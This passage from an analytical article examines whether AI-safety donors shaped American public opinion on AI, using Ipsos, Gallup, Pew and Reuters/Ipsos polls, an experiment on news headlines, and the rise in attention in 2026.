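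Most start-ups in a venture capital firm's portfolio will never train a frontier model, so they have more to fear from laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's original law on AI discrimination, than from the laws on frontier models that Anthropic supported.

Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts to Leading the Future are a clearer sign of intent to influence policy than their investments are. Anyone who treats Anthropic's commercial interest as proof of capture would have to treat Andreessen and Horowitz's interests, and Nvidia's, the same way.

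### The survey behind Sacks's comparison

Sacks's figures, 83% for China and 39% for the United States, match those from an online survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted in 32 countries in spring 2024. Stanford University republished the results in its 2025 AI Index. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. It did not ask about extinction or how fast companies should develop AI.

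Ipsos warned that its sample in China was more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and many have seen incomes rise rapidly as new technology arrived. These factors could explain much of the gap.

The trend weakens Sacks's argument more than the sample does. When Ipsos asked the same question in late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. The gap was 43 points then and 44 points in 2024. American opinion became slightly more favourable over those years, even though donors were spending heavily on AI risk and the extinction warnings of 2023 had received worldwide attention.

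People in other rich countries gave similar answers in 2024. The figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. American campaigns may have had some effect in Canada, where people follow much of the same media, but they are unlikely to explain Dutch opinion.

### What Americans want and what they fear

Americans of both parties support AI regulation, including in surveys that no AI safety group paid for. Gallup ran one in 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Gallup asked people whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Only 9% chose faster development. The Pew Research Center, which pays for its own AI polls, found that Republicans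 and Democrats were about equally worried about AI but differed more in whether they trusted the country to regulate it well.

| Poll and view | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025: keep the rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 79% | 88% |
| Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Pew, 2025: trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44% | 54% | 36% |

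Gallup's question may have exaggerated support for regulation, because few people will say they want less data security. Polls by campaigners warrant more caution. In October 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 adults in which 64% said companies should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it.

By October 2026 public opinion seemed to have hardened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to AI safety, relayed a report that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, though the post he quoted did not include the question asked or the split between the parties. He also quoted David Shor, a Democratic pollster, who found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after hearing about the risk from China.

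People also worry about harms from AI other than extinction, and donors who fear extinction did not need to invent those worries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% that it would cause political chaos, while 61% were concerned about the electricity it uses.

Still, many voters see the donors' main concern as a real risk. In Shor's 2026 polling, 80% of voters thought widespread job losses were at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. These results made it harder to defend Matthew Adelstein's 2025 claim that most people's fears were not the ones the billionaires talked about.

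### Whether messages or events changed opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested how news headlines affect people's worries about AI. Their experiments showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

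The experiments make it plausible that donors' campaigns have some effect, but they did not test donor-funded articles or videos, or show how long the effect lasts outside an experiment. No published study appears to have connected donors' funding to a change in national opinion.

Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, the largest recorded change. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and the pause letter and the statement on extinction made headlines. Either could explain the rise. The letter came from a donor-funded institute, so campaigners probably contributed. But the share did not rise further, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although the donors kept spending.

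The surge in attention in 2026 also had more than one cause. Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz attributed the rise to the attack on Hugging Face and then to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Donors had nothing to do with the attack, but they did fund a group whose staff helped to publicise the resignation. Polls cannot separate the effect of his warning from that of the publicity. Even after that week, voters ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.
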